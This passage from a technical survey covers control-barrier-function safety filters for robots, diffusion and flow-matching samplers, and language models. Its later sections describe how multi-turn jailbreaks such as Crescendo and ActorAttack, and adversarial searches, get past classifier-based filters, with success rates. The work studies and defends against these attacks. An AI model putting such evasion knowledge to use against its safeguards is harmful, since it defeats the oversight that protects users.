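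Even with these improvements, the computation needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving a region along every axis produces 16 pieces in four dimensions and 65,536 in the 16 dimensions of the F-16. A language model's hidden state often has 4,096 dimensions or more, about a thousand times as many as the largest system that Vertovec and colleagues verified. Halving a 4,096-dimensional region once along each axis would produce about 10^1,233 pieces. Bound propagation works in thousands of dimensions over a very small neighbourhood, for example to show that tiny changes to an image do not alter a classifier's answer. But a barrier certificate has to cover the whole safe set, so barriers trained on language-model hidden states have to rely on statistical checks.

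### The extra work that noise creates

When the dynamics are random, the verifier has to bound the average of h over every possible next state. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) does this for networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. It certifies safety using the earlier finite-horizon bound, which applies when h decreases by at most β per step on average.

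To find β, the method divides the states and the noise values into cells. For each pair of cells, bound propagation gives a linear bound on the next value of h in terms of the current state and the noise. The method multiplies this bound by the probability that the noise falls in its cell, replaces the noise with its average within the cell, and adds up the results. If the noise has as many components as the state, the number of dimensions to divide doubles.

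Gaussian noise is unbounded, so dividing its range into finitely many cells leaves some cells infinitely large. The method therefore stops the process when it leaves a bounded region and gives the barrier function h its safest value outside. As a result, the certificate does not count it as a failure when the process jumps over the unsafe states and out of the region.

Over ten steps, the neural barriers certified a safety probability of 99.997 per cent for a linear system with two state variables, 99.2 per cent for a polynomial system with two, and 87.0 per cent for a car with three. The best polynomial barriers reached 99.976 and 68 per cent on the first two systems and certified nothing for the car. Training and checking each network took a few hours, while the polynomial method took minutes for the linear system.

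The car's figure shows how loose such a certificate can be. The car starts 0.95 from the nearest edge of its permitted square and moves 0.1 per step. Its first step runs parallel to that edge, so it can get at most 0.9 closer in ten steps. The true probability of staying inside the square for those ten steps is therefore 100 per cent.

In continuous time, the Itô correction adds the network's second derivatives to the CBF condition. *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function* (2024) trains a barrier for such systems on finitely many states and proves that the condition holds everywhere. The proof uses a bound L on how much the CBF expression can change per unit of distance. If the condition holds at a sample with a margin of η, it also holds everywhere within η/L of that sample. Enough samples cover the whole region, but the number required again grows exponentially with the dimension.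 To keep L small, training has to restrict how fast the network, its gradient and its second derivatives change.

*Stochastic Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to ReLU networks. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist, so a program that computes the Itô correction by ordinary differentiation would return zero. For example, let h = 1 − |x|, where x is a standard Brownian motion that starts at zero. After a hundredth of a second, h has fallen by 0.08 on average, entirely because of the kink. The paper accounts for this effect with the local-time term in Tanaka's formula. It tests the method on a pendulum, a standard two-variable problem and a unicycle.

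### Testing on held-out cases

A designer who cannot prove the condition could try to detect violations while the system runs. In a system without noise, one transition in which h falls too fast disproves the barrier. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) notes that one transition is not enough when the condition applies to the average value of h, because a single large fall may be due to chance. The evidence has to come from many transitions or many runs.

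Conformal prediction, whose uses in control *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys, turns such evidence into a threshold. Suppose the trained h gives some unsafe cases a positive score. Instead of blocking only the cases with h < 0, the filter can block every case with h ≤ q and choose q so that it misses at most a share δ of unsafe cases. To find q, collect n unsafe cases that played no part in training, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position

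k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

A new unsafe case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it scores above q is therefore at most 1 − k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. The position k can't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. For δ = 0.01, the designer needs at least 99 unsafe cases, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score among them. With fewer, the filter must block everything to meet the target. The method doesn't limit how many safe cases the filter blocks, and that number can be very large if h is poorly trained.

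The 1 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, there is a 37 per cent chance that the threshold misses more than 1 per cent of unsafe cases, and a 5 per cent chance that it misses more than 3 per cent. A designer who wants confidence in one particular filter can fix the threshold and test it on fresh cases. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 4.9 per cent for p = 0.01 and n = 300. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

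After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If the designer adjusts the filter after a failure and repeats the test on the same cases, the calculation no longer applies.

When testing a controller, each trial has to be a whole run. Successive steps of one run are strongly related, so three runs of 100 steps are not 300 trials. The measured failure rate is also an average over starting states, so it is the same for a filter that always fails from 1 per cent of starting states and never from the others as for one that fails 1 per cent of the time from every state. A formal proof would expose the bad starting states, whereas 300 random runs would have about a 5 per cent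 chance of missing them all.

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. An adversary breaks the assumption by searching for unsafe cases that score well, because the new case is then not equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores. Even without a search, someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a filter that misses 1 per cent of unsafe cases has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe case through.

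A change in the inputs has the same effect without any hostile intent. If the calibration cases are all in English, the threshold's guarantee does not cover cases in French. The filter can also cause such a change. If the designer estimates the model error e from recordings of the unfiltered system, the filter may steer the system into states that those recordings never covered, where the error can be larger. Recording the system with the filter on reduces the problem, but every later change to the filter requires new data.

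## Constraining what a diffusion model generates

A filter for a diffusion model doesn't need the margin for model error e that a filter for a physical machine needs, because the sampler is a program that runs the learned dynamics themselves. Sampling also follows an SDE, so the theory from the earlier sections applies almost directly. The guarantees cover only what the model generates, so a robot given a generated plan may still depart from it.

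### Sampling as a controlled system

Training takes a data point, such as an image or a list of robot positions, and adds noise according to

dx = f(x,t) dt + σ(t) dW

until almost nothing but Gaussian noise remains at t = T. To generate, the sampler starts from fresh noise and runs the process backwards. With s = T − t as the sampling time, the reverse-time SDE in the form that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, use becomes

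dx = [−f(x,t) + σ(t)²∇log p_t(x)] ds + σ(t) dW.

Here p_t is the distribution of the data at noise level t. The gradient ∇log p_t, called the score, points towards more probable samples. The network learns to predict the noise in a sample. Dividing that prediction by the noise's standard deviation and reversing its sign gives an estimate of the score.

Suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and take f = 0, σ = 1 and T = 1. Then p_t is Gaussian with variance 0.01 + t, so the reverse drift is −x/(0.01 + t). This drift pulls the sample towards zero at a rate that rises from about 1 at the start of generation (t = 1) to 100 at the end (t = 0). Early steps are mostly random and determine only coarse features, while late steps determine the details.

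The filter adds its correction u inside the bracket, so u acts directly on every coordinate of the sample. L_g h is then the gradient of h, and the relative degree is one wherever that gradient is nonzero.

Unlike a physical controller, the sampler draws the noise itself, so the filter can correct each step after the noise is known, as the last operation in that step. The first two methods below work in this order, and neither uses an Itô correction or a bound on the exit probability.

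### SafeDiffuser

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) filters a model that generates whole plans. A plan is a list of future states, 384 in the maze task, and the model denoises the full list in 256 steps. SafeDiffuser applies the CBF condition in sampling time, which runs over the denoising steps, and not in the time at which the robot should reach each planned state.

At each denoising step, the model proposes a new plan, noise included. Dividing the proposed change by the step length gives a nominal velocity v_nom for the plan. The filter then solves a QP for the velocity v closest to v_nom that satisfies

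∇h(x_k)·v_k ≥ −c(h(x_k) − m)

for every planned state x_k, where c is a positive constant and m a small margin.

The margin is needed because the initial noise usually puts some planned states inside obstacles. With m = 0, the condition guarantees only that h approaches zero from below. The first version of *SafeDiffuser* (2023) relied on random noise to carry the state across the boundary, and its lowest values of h in the maze were a few ten-millionths below zero. With a positive m, h approaches m and crosses zero on the way. The maze experiments use c = 1 and m = 0.01. A planned state that starts near an obstacle's centre, where h is about −1, needs about five steps to become safe, since 1.01·e^(−5) is less than 0.01.

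This calculation treats sampling time as continuous. In a finite step, h may change by more or less than its gradient predicts. For constraints on staying outside an ellipse, h curves upwards, so its true value is never below the prediction. For constraints on staying below a roof or within joint limits, h is linear and the prediction is exact. All of the paper's constraints are of these kinds, so a finite step never leaves h lower than predicted.

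### Plans that get stuck

Enforcing the constraint from the first denoising step can trap a planned position on the wrong side of an obstacle. Suppose the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The initial noise puts one planned position at (−1.2, 0), while its neighbours settle near (1.5, 0). The network moves the stray position right, towards its neighbours, but the filter stops it at the edge of the disc, at about (−1, 0). Every position in the finished plan is safe, but the move from this one to the next crosses the obstacle.

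Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, meaning a planned state on the boundary that is too far from the state before it. They state that convex obstacles create no traps, because a position can slide around the edge. The disc is convex, but a position that the network pulls directly towards the centre has no sideways motion, and one that does slide may run out of steps before it gets around.

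Two variants tighten the constraint late in sampling. The relaxed version adds a slack variable with a weight of 100, which drops to zero for the last ten steps. Before those steps, with a gradient of length 1, the filter corrects only about 0.01 per cent of any shortfall. The time-varying version lets the obstacles grow during sampling. An elliptical obstacle has about 8 per cent of its final width with ten steps left and 71 per cent with five left. In both versions, the network can arrange the plan almost freely before the filter pushes it out of the obstacles.

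The maze contains two obstacles that were absent from the training data, an ellipse and a more box-like shape called a super-ellipse. The table gives results over 100 runs. Truncation moves unsafe states to the boundary, and classifier guidance pushes them along the gradient of h without a hard constraint. The score measures how well a simulated agent reaches its goal when it follows the plans.

| Method | Lowest h, ellipse | Lowest h, super-ellipse | Score | Plans with a trapped state | Seconds per step |
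|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.98 | −0.89 | 1.60 | – | 0.006 |
| Truncation | 0.00 | −0.76 | 1.58 | – | 0.024 |
| Classifier guidance | −0.79 | −0.98 | 0.38 | – | 0.053 |
| Constraint from the start | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.52 | 100% | 0.106 |
| Relaxed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.56 | 46% | 0.107 |
| Time-varying | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.54 | 47% | 0.107 |
| Relaxed, last ten steps only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.53 | 39% | 0.011 |

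The filtered versions differ in score by less than the spread between runs. Filtered plans are about as probable under the original model as unfiltered ones, with a negative log-likelihood of 4.4 to 4.6 against 4.5. Classifier guidance raises it to 7.0. The paper describes the relaxed and time-varying versions as free of traps, but its figures show that these versions only reduce trapping. Enforcing at most two constraints per state allows a closed-form solution, which cuts the time to 0.007 seconds per step.

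In a simulated walking task with a low roof, the filter raised the lowest h from −9.4 to 0.0, and the average score fell from 0.35 to 0.31. In a task where a robot arm moves objects, respecting the joint limits raised the average reward from 0.65 to 0.93. Xiao and colleagues calculate h from the planned states, so these results do not show how often the robots broke the constraints while moving. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several agents by adding a barrier for each pair.

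### A safe set that shrinks during sampling

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, relax the constraint until it includes the initial noise, then tighten it over the whole run. They replace h with

h̃(x,t) = h(x) + r(t),

where r starts slightly above the initial violation and falls to zero at t = 0. If a sample starts at 3 and has to end at or below 1, for example, the limit might start at 3.1 and pass 2.05 halfway through. SafeDiffuser's time-varying version rests on the same idea but does most of the tightening in the last few steps.

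The filter sees the noise for the current step, then chooses the smallest correction for which

h̃(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h̃(now),

with αΔt at most 1. The proof takes one line. Since h̃ starts at or above zero and each step multiplies its lower limit by a non-negative number, it never becomes negative, and at the end h̃ = h. The argument holds for every sequence of noise draws and for safe sets of any shape, as long as a suitable correction exists at each step. It doesn't conflict with the result that bounded inputs cannot guarantee safety with probability one. The correction has no upper limit, and it depends on noise that a physical controller could not see in advance.

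To obtain a QP, however, the algorithm replaces h̃ with a linear approximation, so it does not enforce this exact condition. Many of the paper's constraints require the sample to stay close to a reference, so h curves downwards and the approximation overestimates how safe the sample is. Suppose a pixel's three colour values must match a reference, with h = 0.005 minus the squared distance, and the pixel is off by 0.05 in red only, so h = 0.0025. If noise moves green by 0.1, the linear approximation does not change, but h falls to −0.0075.

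The average of this missed term is the Itô correction. It is proportional to Δt at each step, so using smaller steps does not eliminate its total. In the image experiments, the largest gap between h̃ and its linear prediction at any step ranged from 5.8 to 22.7, depending on how r(t) falls, while the final tolerance was 0.005. A schedule that tightens early gave the smallest gap. The gain of α = 0.5 also makes recovery slow, because the condition requires an early shortfall to shrink by only 39 per cent over the whole run.

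Even so, Gadginmath and colleagues report that every final sample satisfied its constraint. The theorem alone does not explain this result, because it covers a different problem from the one the algorithm solves. To guarantee the constraint, a user can evaluate h on each finished sample and discard any that fail.

### The cost in sample quality

The paper also bounds how far the filter shifts the distribution of samples, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The bound is

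½ E[Σ ‖u_k‖²Δt/σ(t_k)²],

summed over the steps. A correction of a given size therefore costs less early on, when σ is large, which is the argument for tightening gradually from the start.

This bound is valid if the filter chooses u before the sampler draws the noise, but here the filter chooses it afterwards. For a single-step sampler with the constraint x ≥ 0 and αΔt = 1, the filter moves every negative outcome to exactly zero. The outcome x = 0 then has positive probability with the filter and probability zero without it, so the divergence is infinite, while the formula gives a finite number. Therefore, only the experiments support early correction.

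The main image test uses a public model that generates bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels. The filter must reproduce a given picture of a window in a patch of 50 by 70 pixels, with a separate barrier for each pixel. Gadginmath and colleagues compared 500 filtered images with 500 unfiltered ones, after masking the patch. The Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 7.35 to about 6.6. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares image statistics, was about 47 for all four schedules. The researchers did not report this distance for two sets of unfiltered images, so it is unclear how much of the 47 comes from the filter. The QP took about 33 milliseconds per step, and they reported a total overhead of 13 per cent.

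In a second test, the bottom third of the image had to be dark. Projecting the image onto the constraint at every step produced a flat black band, whereas the gradual filter produced dark furniture. Another test, using a single random seed, switched the filter off partway through sampling. With 5 per cent of sampling time left, this made no visible difference. With 30 per cent left, the window lost its fine lines, and with 60 per cent left, the view through it disappeared. So early corrections place the window, but later ones still affect the image.

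The method worked poorly with Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed latent state z and then decodes it into an image. The window came out blurred and in the wrong colours, so the filter must have failed to make the final z satisfy h(D(z)) ≥ 0, where D is the decoder. Perhaps D curves too sharply for a linear approximation, or no latent state decodes to that exact window. Gadginmath and colleagues blame D's lack of an inverse, but any z that satisfied the condition would decode to an image that met the constraint, whether or not D was invertible. They also tried image classifiers as barriers for harmful content. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images high scores, so the filter did not correct them.

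### Flow matching

Flow matching removes the noise from the sampling steps. The network learns a velocity field that carries noise to data, and the sampler follows

dx = [v(x,s) + u] ds.

Only the starting point is random, so the deterministic CBF condition applies and there is no Itô correction. Gadginmath and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, the sample always stays inside their shrinking set. The linear approximation now omits a term proportional to Δs² at each step, so the total error shrinks as the steps get smaller. The KL divergence is no longer useful, and Gadginmath and colleagues suggest measuring the filter's effect by the total of ‖u‖² over sampling time.

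They describe two earlier ways of combining flow matching with CBFs. *SafeFlowMatcher*, by Yang and co-authors (2025), generates a candidate path first and corrects it in a separate phase. *Safe Flow Matching*, by Dai and co-authors (2025), forces the sample into the safe set by a deadline, using a gain that grows without limit. (Gadginmath and colleagues say the same of SafeDiffuser, but its gain is constant.)

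To see how a deadline works, let r be the sampling time left out of a total of T, and require ḣ ≥ −(k/r)h. If this holds with equality, then

h = h₀(r/T)^k,

which reaches zero exactly at the deadline. With k = 2 and T = 1, a sample that starts at h = −1 has reached −0.25 halfway through and −0.01 with a tenth of the time left. The growing gain does no harm on this path, because h shrinks faster. But if a coarse step leaves the sample at −0.1 with 1 per cent of the time left, h has to rise at a rate of 20, compared with 2 at the start.

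Flow matching usually needs fewer steps than diffusion, which matters when a robot has to replan quickly. In *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control*, Lee, Bui and colleagues (2026) left diffusion planners out of their tests on a real robot because denoising took too long. Their planner generates a path in a single pass and encourages safety through training and a penalty, without a hard constraint.

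### From the plan to the robot

Zhang and colleagues measure violations in the plan and in its execution. Their constrained diffusers avoid solving a QP by limiting the average violation over the distribution of plans. Let c(x) be positive when a plan breaks the constraint. At each denoising step, the primal-dual version subtracts λ∇c(x) from the score. It then raises λ in proportion to the average violation, or lowers it if the average of c(x) is negative, but never below zero. A second version, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty.

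These two versions add fresh noise after the push and do not then correct for that noise. A limit on the average also lets safe plans offset unsafe ones. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee for each sample. They prove convergence to a local optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity, but only for a simplified sampler that uses Langevin steps, which draw samples from a fixed distribution. A reverse diffusion step also has to move the sample from one noise level to the next. A third version, which builds on earlier work, projects each plan onto the constraint after adding the noise.

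The methods also apply a CBF condition along the plan, requiring h at each planned state to be at least (1 − α) times its value at the previous state. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, computes the action that takes the robot from its current state to the next planned state. The robot executes that action, and the diffusion model plans again.

In the larger of two mazes, the primal-dual version reduced total planned violations from 12.4 to 0.07 and took 0.0028 seconds per step, compared with 0.0022 without a filter. SafeDiffuser with its QP had no violations but took 0.22 seconds. The next table covers three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper and a swimmer with limits on joint speed, and a ball that must avoid a moving obstacle. The planned figures are total violations, and the executed figures are violation rates. All are averages over ten environments.

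| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed | Ball, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.55 | 4.8% | 8.38 | 1.30% | 37.7% |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0.27% | 0 | 0.97% | 21.9% |
| Projection | 0 | 0.29% | 0 | 0.81% | 25.8% |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.41% | 0.17 | 0.07% | 2.2% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.09% | 0.08 | 0.03% | 1.6% |

SafeDiffuser's plans for the swimmer never broke the limit, but the swimmer broke it more than ten times as often when following them as when following the primal-dual plans. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inverse dynamics model, which learned from expert demonstrations and is less accurate on plans that differ from them. A hard constraint can push a plan further from the demonstrations. In the ball task, the planner also receives only the obstacle's current position, with no information about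 how it will move. When the ball started in contact with the obstacle, even the primal-dual version had a violation rate of 67.5 per cent.

The planner can narrow this gap by using a model of the robot during sampling. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) follow each denoising step with model predictive control, which adjusts the plan to respect the robot's dynamics and the safety constraints. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in four simulated scenarios with a Franka robot arm, and also tested the method on a physical arm. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same mismatch in flow-based planners. Once the plan depends on a model of the robot, the filter again needs a margin for that model's error.

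## Filtering tokens and dialogue turns

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the vocabulary is finite, a filter can score the text that would result from each possible next token before one is drawn at random. If the score is right, the filter can rule out failure at each step without a model of the noise. A filter can also act on whole turns of a conversation, but the next state then depends on what the user writes, and the designer has to learn a model of it.

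### Removing tokens

Let x_k be the text after k new tokens. Given x_k, the language model assigns each token t a probability P(t). The sampler draws one token and appends it to form x_{k+1}. The state must be the whole text because P depends on all of it. The filter changes P, and the discrete-time conditions apply.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, built a filter for this system, and Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, revised and extended it. Unlike methods that change a network's hidden states, it needs only the token probabilities and a text classifier. Their classifier is a RoBERTa model, a fairly small network that sorts text into positive, neutral and negative. They define

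h(x) = p(positive) − max(p(neutral), p(negative)),

so the safe set contains the texts that the classifier labels positive. For each candidate token, the filter appends it to the text, runs the classifier and removes the token unless

h(x_k with t appended) ≥ a·h(x_k),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, p_A. If h starts at or above zero, it never falls below a^k·h(x₀), whichever tokens the sampler draws. With a = 0 the filter is a simple blocker, which removes only tokens that would make h negative.

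Rescaling corresponds to the QP in a robot's safety filter. Among all distributions that use only permitted tokens, the rescaled one, Q_A, has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P. For any such distribution Q, the divergence from P equals the divergence from Q_A plus −ln p_A. The second term does not depend on Q, and the first is zero only when Q = Q_A. The size of the smallest intervention, measured by its divergence from P, is therefore −ln p_A.

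### An example with three tokens

Suppose the text so far is "I loved the film, and the ending was", with h = 0.5, and the model considers only three tokens. The last three columns give the tokens' probabilities after filtering.

| Token | P | Next h | Blocking, a = 0 | Every token, a = 0.8 | Average, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 50% | 0.6 | 62.5% | 100% | 60% |
| abrupt | 30% | 0.3 | 37.5% | 0% | 29% |
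| awful | 20% | −0.4 | 0% | 0% | 11% |

With a = 0.8, the next h must be at least 0.4. This rules out "abrupt", even though the text would still count as positive with that word. The penalty is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for blocking and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for the stricter filter.

The last column requires only that the expected next h be at least 0.4. Without a filter, it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.31. Multiplying each probability by e^(λh), with λ about 0.74, and rescaling gives the closest distribution that meets the requirement. "Awful" keeps an 11 per cent chance because the good outcomes offset it in the average. With a = 0.5, the expected next h would need to be only 0.25, so the filter would leave P unchanged because 0.31 is already high enough. Miyaoka and Inoue also mention tolerating a small failure probability at each token, but the chance of at least one failure would grow with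 the length of the text.

### When no token passes

If every candidate fails, p_A is zero and the rescaling divides by zero. The definition of a CBF excludes such states, but Miyaoka and Inoue do not prove that their classifier satisfies that definition. Their algorithm goes down the vocabulary in order of probability until it has found 30 tokens that pass, but it does not specify what to do if fewer than 30 pass.

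*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) treats guardrails for AI agents as safety filters, and its definition includes a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between policies. The obvious fallback for a text filter is to end the text. If the end-of-text marker leaves h unchanged, it passes the condition whenever h ≥ 0. But the text may then break off mid-sentence, so a designer might prefer to back up a few tokens and try a different continuation.

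### Does it beat simple blocking?

The 2024 experiment used Llama 3 8B and a single prompt, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but", to generate 100 continuations of up to 30 tokens with each filter. Both the blocker and the CBF filter kept all of them positive. The blocker rejected an average of 210 candidate tokens per continuation, compared with 138 for the CBF filter at a = 0.2 and 162 at a = 0.7. The CBF filter's rule is stricter, but it can reject fewer tokens in total because it keeps the text away from the boundary. Under blocking, h was often just above zero, where many candidates fail.

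This advantage mostly disappeared in the 2025 experiment, which used 50 prompts. Each prompt was the first five tokens of a Reddit comment. The comments started positive, but the unfiltered model continued them in a non-positive way. GPT-5-mini rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Rejected tokens | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
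| Blocking, a = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| a = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| a = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| a = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| a = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| a = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

Two of the intermediate settings rejected fewer tokens than blocking did, and two rejected more. Miyaoka and Inoue recommend a value strictly between 0 and 1, but they give no error bars, and the differences between a = 0 and a = 0.6 follow no pattern. The number of rejected tokens is also a poor measure of intervention, because it gives a token with a probability of one in a million the same weight as the model's first choice, whereas −ln p_A would weight them correctly.

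The positiveness column shows how much the filter depends on the classifier. For a up to 0.8, the filter kept h at or above zero, yet GPT-5-mini's rating rose only from 0.24 to between 0.35 and 0.39. At a = 1, the filter does not allow h to fall, and one continuation of "I agree with you on" ended in a string of cheerful hashtags. The continuation satisfied the classifier but was not a sensible sentence. A filter against dangerous instructions would have the same weakness, with more serious consequences, because its guarantee would still hold when the classifier failed to recognise instructions as dangerous.

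### Scoring unfinished sentences

The classifier learned from complete texts, but the filter applies it to fragments such as "It is a". A fragment can also score badly even if the full sentence is good. In Miyaoka and Inoue's example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", the filter might stop the sentence at the third word.

The remedy is to look several tokens ahead. The unfiltered model drafts blocks of three tokens, the filter keeps those that satisfy the condition at the end of the block, and the sampler picks one of them. The text may leave the safe set within a block as long as it returns by the end. With two permitted blocks at each step and a = 0.2, none of the final texts were non-positive. An existing method that picks the higher-scoring of two blocks, without any condition, left 30 per cent of texts non-positive, but with five blocks neither method left any.

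The look-ahead filter also scored higher on naturalness, 0.72 against 0.59 with two blocks, but the condition may explain little of this difference. The algorithm draws blocks from the model and then chooses among them in proportion to their probability, so probability counts twice, which favours conventional wording.

Looking ahead takes more time, from 0.16 seconds per token with two blocks to 0.42 with five. Even the one-token filter must find 900 candidates that pass to generate 30 tokens. Counting rejected candidates, the classifier scores about 1,200 to 1,500 texts when a is at most 0.8. This slowed generation by only about a fifth because the classifier is small. A classifier large enough to judge whether chemistry advice is dangerous would need far more computation.

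### A barrier for conversations

Someone who wants harmful instructions can spread the request over several turns that each look innocent. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025; journal version 2026) treat the conversation as a system whose input u_k is the user's query at turn k. In robotics the controller sets the input, but here it may come from an attacker, and the filter can only pass it or block it.

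A pretrained sentence model turns each query into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that are similar for texts of similar meaning. A small network f then updates a latent state,

z_k = f(z_{k−1}, u_k), with z₀ = 0.

During training, a second network predicts the embedding of the model's response from z_k and u_k, and minimizing the prediction error trains f to keep the information in z that helps predict responses. Because z is computed without the actual response, the filter can act before the model answers, and one filter can serve many models. But if two users ask the same questions, their conversations have the same state even if the model refused one of them and gave the other dangerous details.

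A third network predicts how GPT-4o would rate the coming turn on a scale from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as a successful attack. With the sign reversed to match the convention used here,

h(z_{k−1}, u_k) = (probability of the likeliest safe rating) − (probability of a 5).

If the four safe ratings have probabilities of 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent and the unsafe rating, 5, has a probability of 40 per cent, then h = −0.1. The filter blocks the query even though the turn has a 60 per cent chance of being safe.

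Under the invariance condition, a state is safe if h stays above a threshold η for every reasonable query the user could make next. The theorem requires this of the current state and of every state that such a query could lead to. Nobody can list all reasonable queries, so Hu and colleagues assume that each recorded attack query was the worst possible one at its turn. They penalise the network when h is too low on a safe turn or too high on an unsafe one. They also penalise it when h does not remain safe at the following turn, except near the end of a conversation, where the attack may be about to succeed.

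At each turn, the filter blocks the query if h ≤ η. It does not limit how fast h falls, so it is closer to a classifier with a memory than to the CBF conditions of the earlier sections. The proof also treats every response predicted to be safe as safe. This requires a predictor that never errs, and Hu and colleagues give no bound on its errors.

### Results on attacks and ordinary questions

Hu and colleagues trained the barrier on attacks against GPT-3.5 and tested it with 200 harmful requests. ActorAttack asks about people and things related to its harmful target, while Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates. The table gives success rates for these two attacks and a third. It also gives two measures of usefulness, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10.

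| Test | GPT-4o, no filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 | Llama 3 8B, no filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Crescendo | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Opposite-day | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| MMLU | 87.0 | 85.1 | 62.7 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 46.7 |
| MT-Bench | 9.35 | 9.23 | 8.77 | 7.96 | 7.90 | 7.42 |

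At η = 0 the filter barely affects harmless use but stops few of the Crescendo and Opposite-day attacks. At η = 0.001 it stops many more, but it also blocks more than a quarter of the MMLU questions that the models would have answered correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of context in these general-knowledge questions. The filter interferes less with conversations. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it raised GPT-4o's refusal rate only from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent.

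Such a small change in η probably matters so much because of how they trained h. With η = 0 during training, the penalty on a safe turn vanishes as soon as h is positive, so training doesn't push h any higher. In one of their examples, the user starts with questions about heist films, and h falls from 0.62 to 0.001 when the user asks how the characters plan their heists. The filter finally blocks a request for a full heist plan, where h = −0.0002.

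The next-turn penalty seems to help. At η = 0, ActorAttack succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 38.5 per cent of cases without the penalty and 13.5 per cent with it. The gains against the other two attacks were smaller. Fine-tuning Llama to refuse the training attacks defended better against ActorAttack and Crescendo than the barrier at η = 0, but not better than the barrier at η = 0.001.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the barrier on Llama 3.1 8B with seven attacks and 120 harmful requests. On average, the barrier cut the attacks' success rate from 75 to 51 per cent. The rate for ActorAttack fell from 45 to 7.5 per cent and that for ICON, which embeds requests in an authoritative setting, from 87 to 7.5 per cent. The rate for X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the attack, fell only from 91 to 86 per cent. The barrier's training data included Crescendo but not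 ICON, yet Crescendo's rate fell only from 74 to 60 per cent, so the presence of an attack in the training data does not explain the pattern.

Their own defence, TRACE, trains the model to assess the conversation in writing before each answer, weighing an innocent reading against a hostile one. It lowered the average to 14.5 per cent and barely affected answers to harmless but sensitive questions. The assessment takes about 250 tokens on an ordinary turn and 520 on an attack turn. The barrier runs once per turn and needs only an embedding model and some small networks, with about 115 million parameters in total.

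*One Turn Too Late* describes a defence that also evaluates the response the model is about to give. It tries to identify the earliest turn at which that response would give the user enough to cause harm. Unlike the dialogue barrier, this filter can distinguish a refusal from a leak, but the model has to write the response before the filter can check it and, if necessary, withhold it.

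## Steering the hidden states of language models

A filter can also change the hidden states from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities, whereas the filters in the previous section leave the model's internal computation unchanged. The hidden states form a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer, so there are two ways to define time. If time is depth, the state is the set of all token vectors, which changes from layer to layer. Time can also be the position in the text, and the designer then picks one layer and follows its hidden state from one token to the next. CBF filters exist for both definitions and use the deterministic condition in each case.

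### Depth as time

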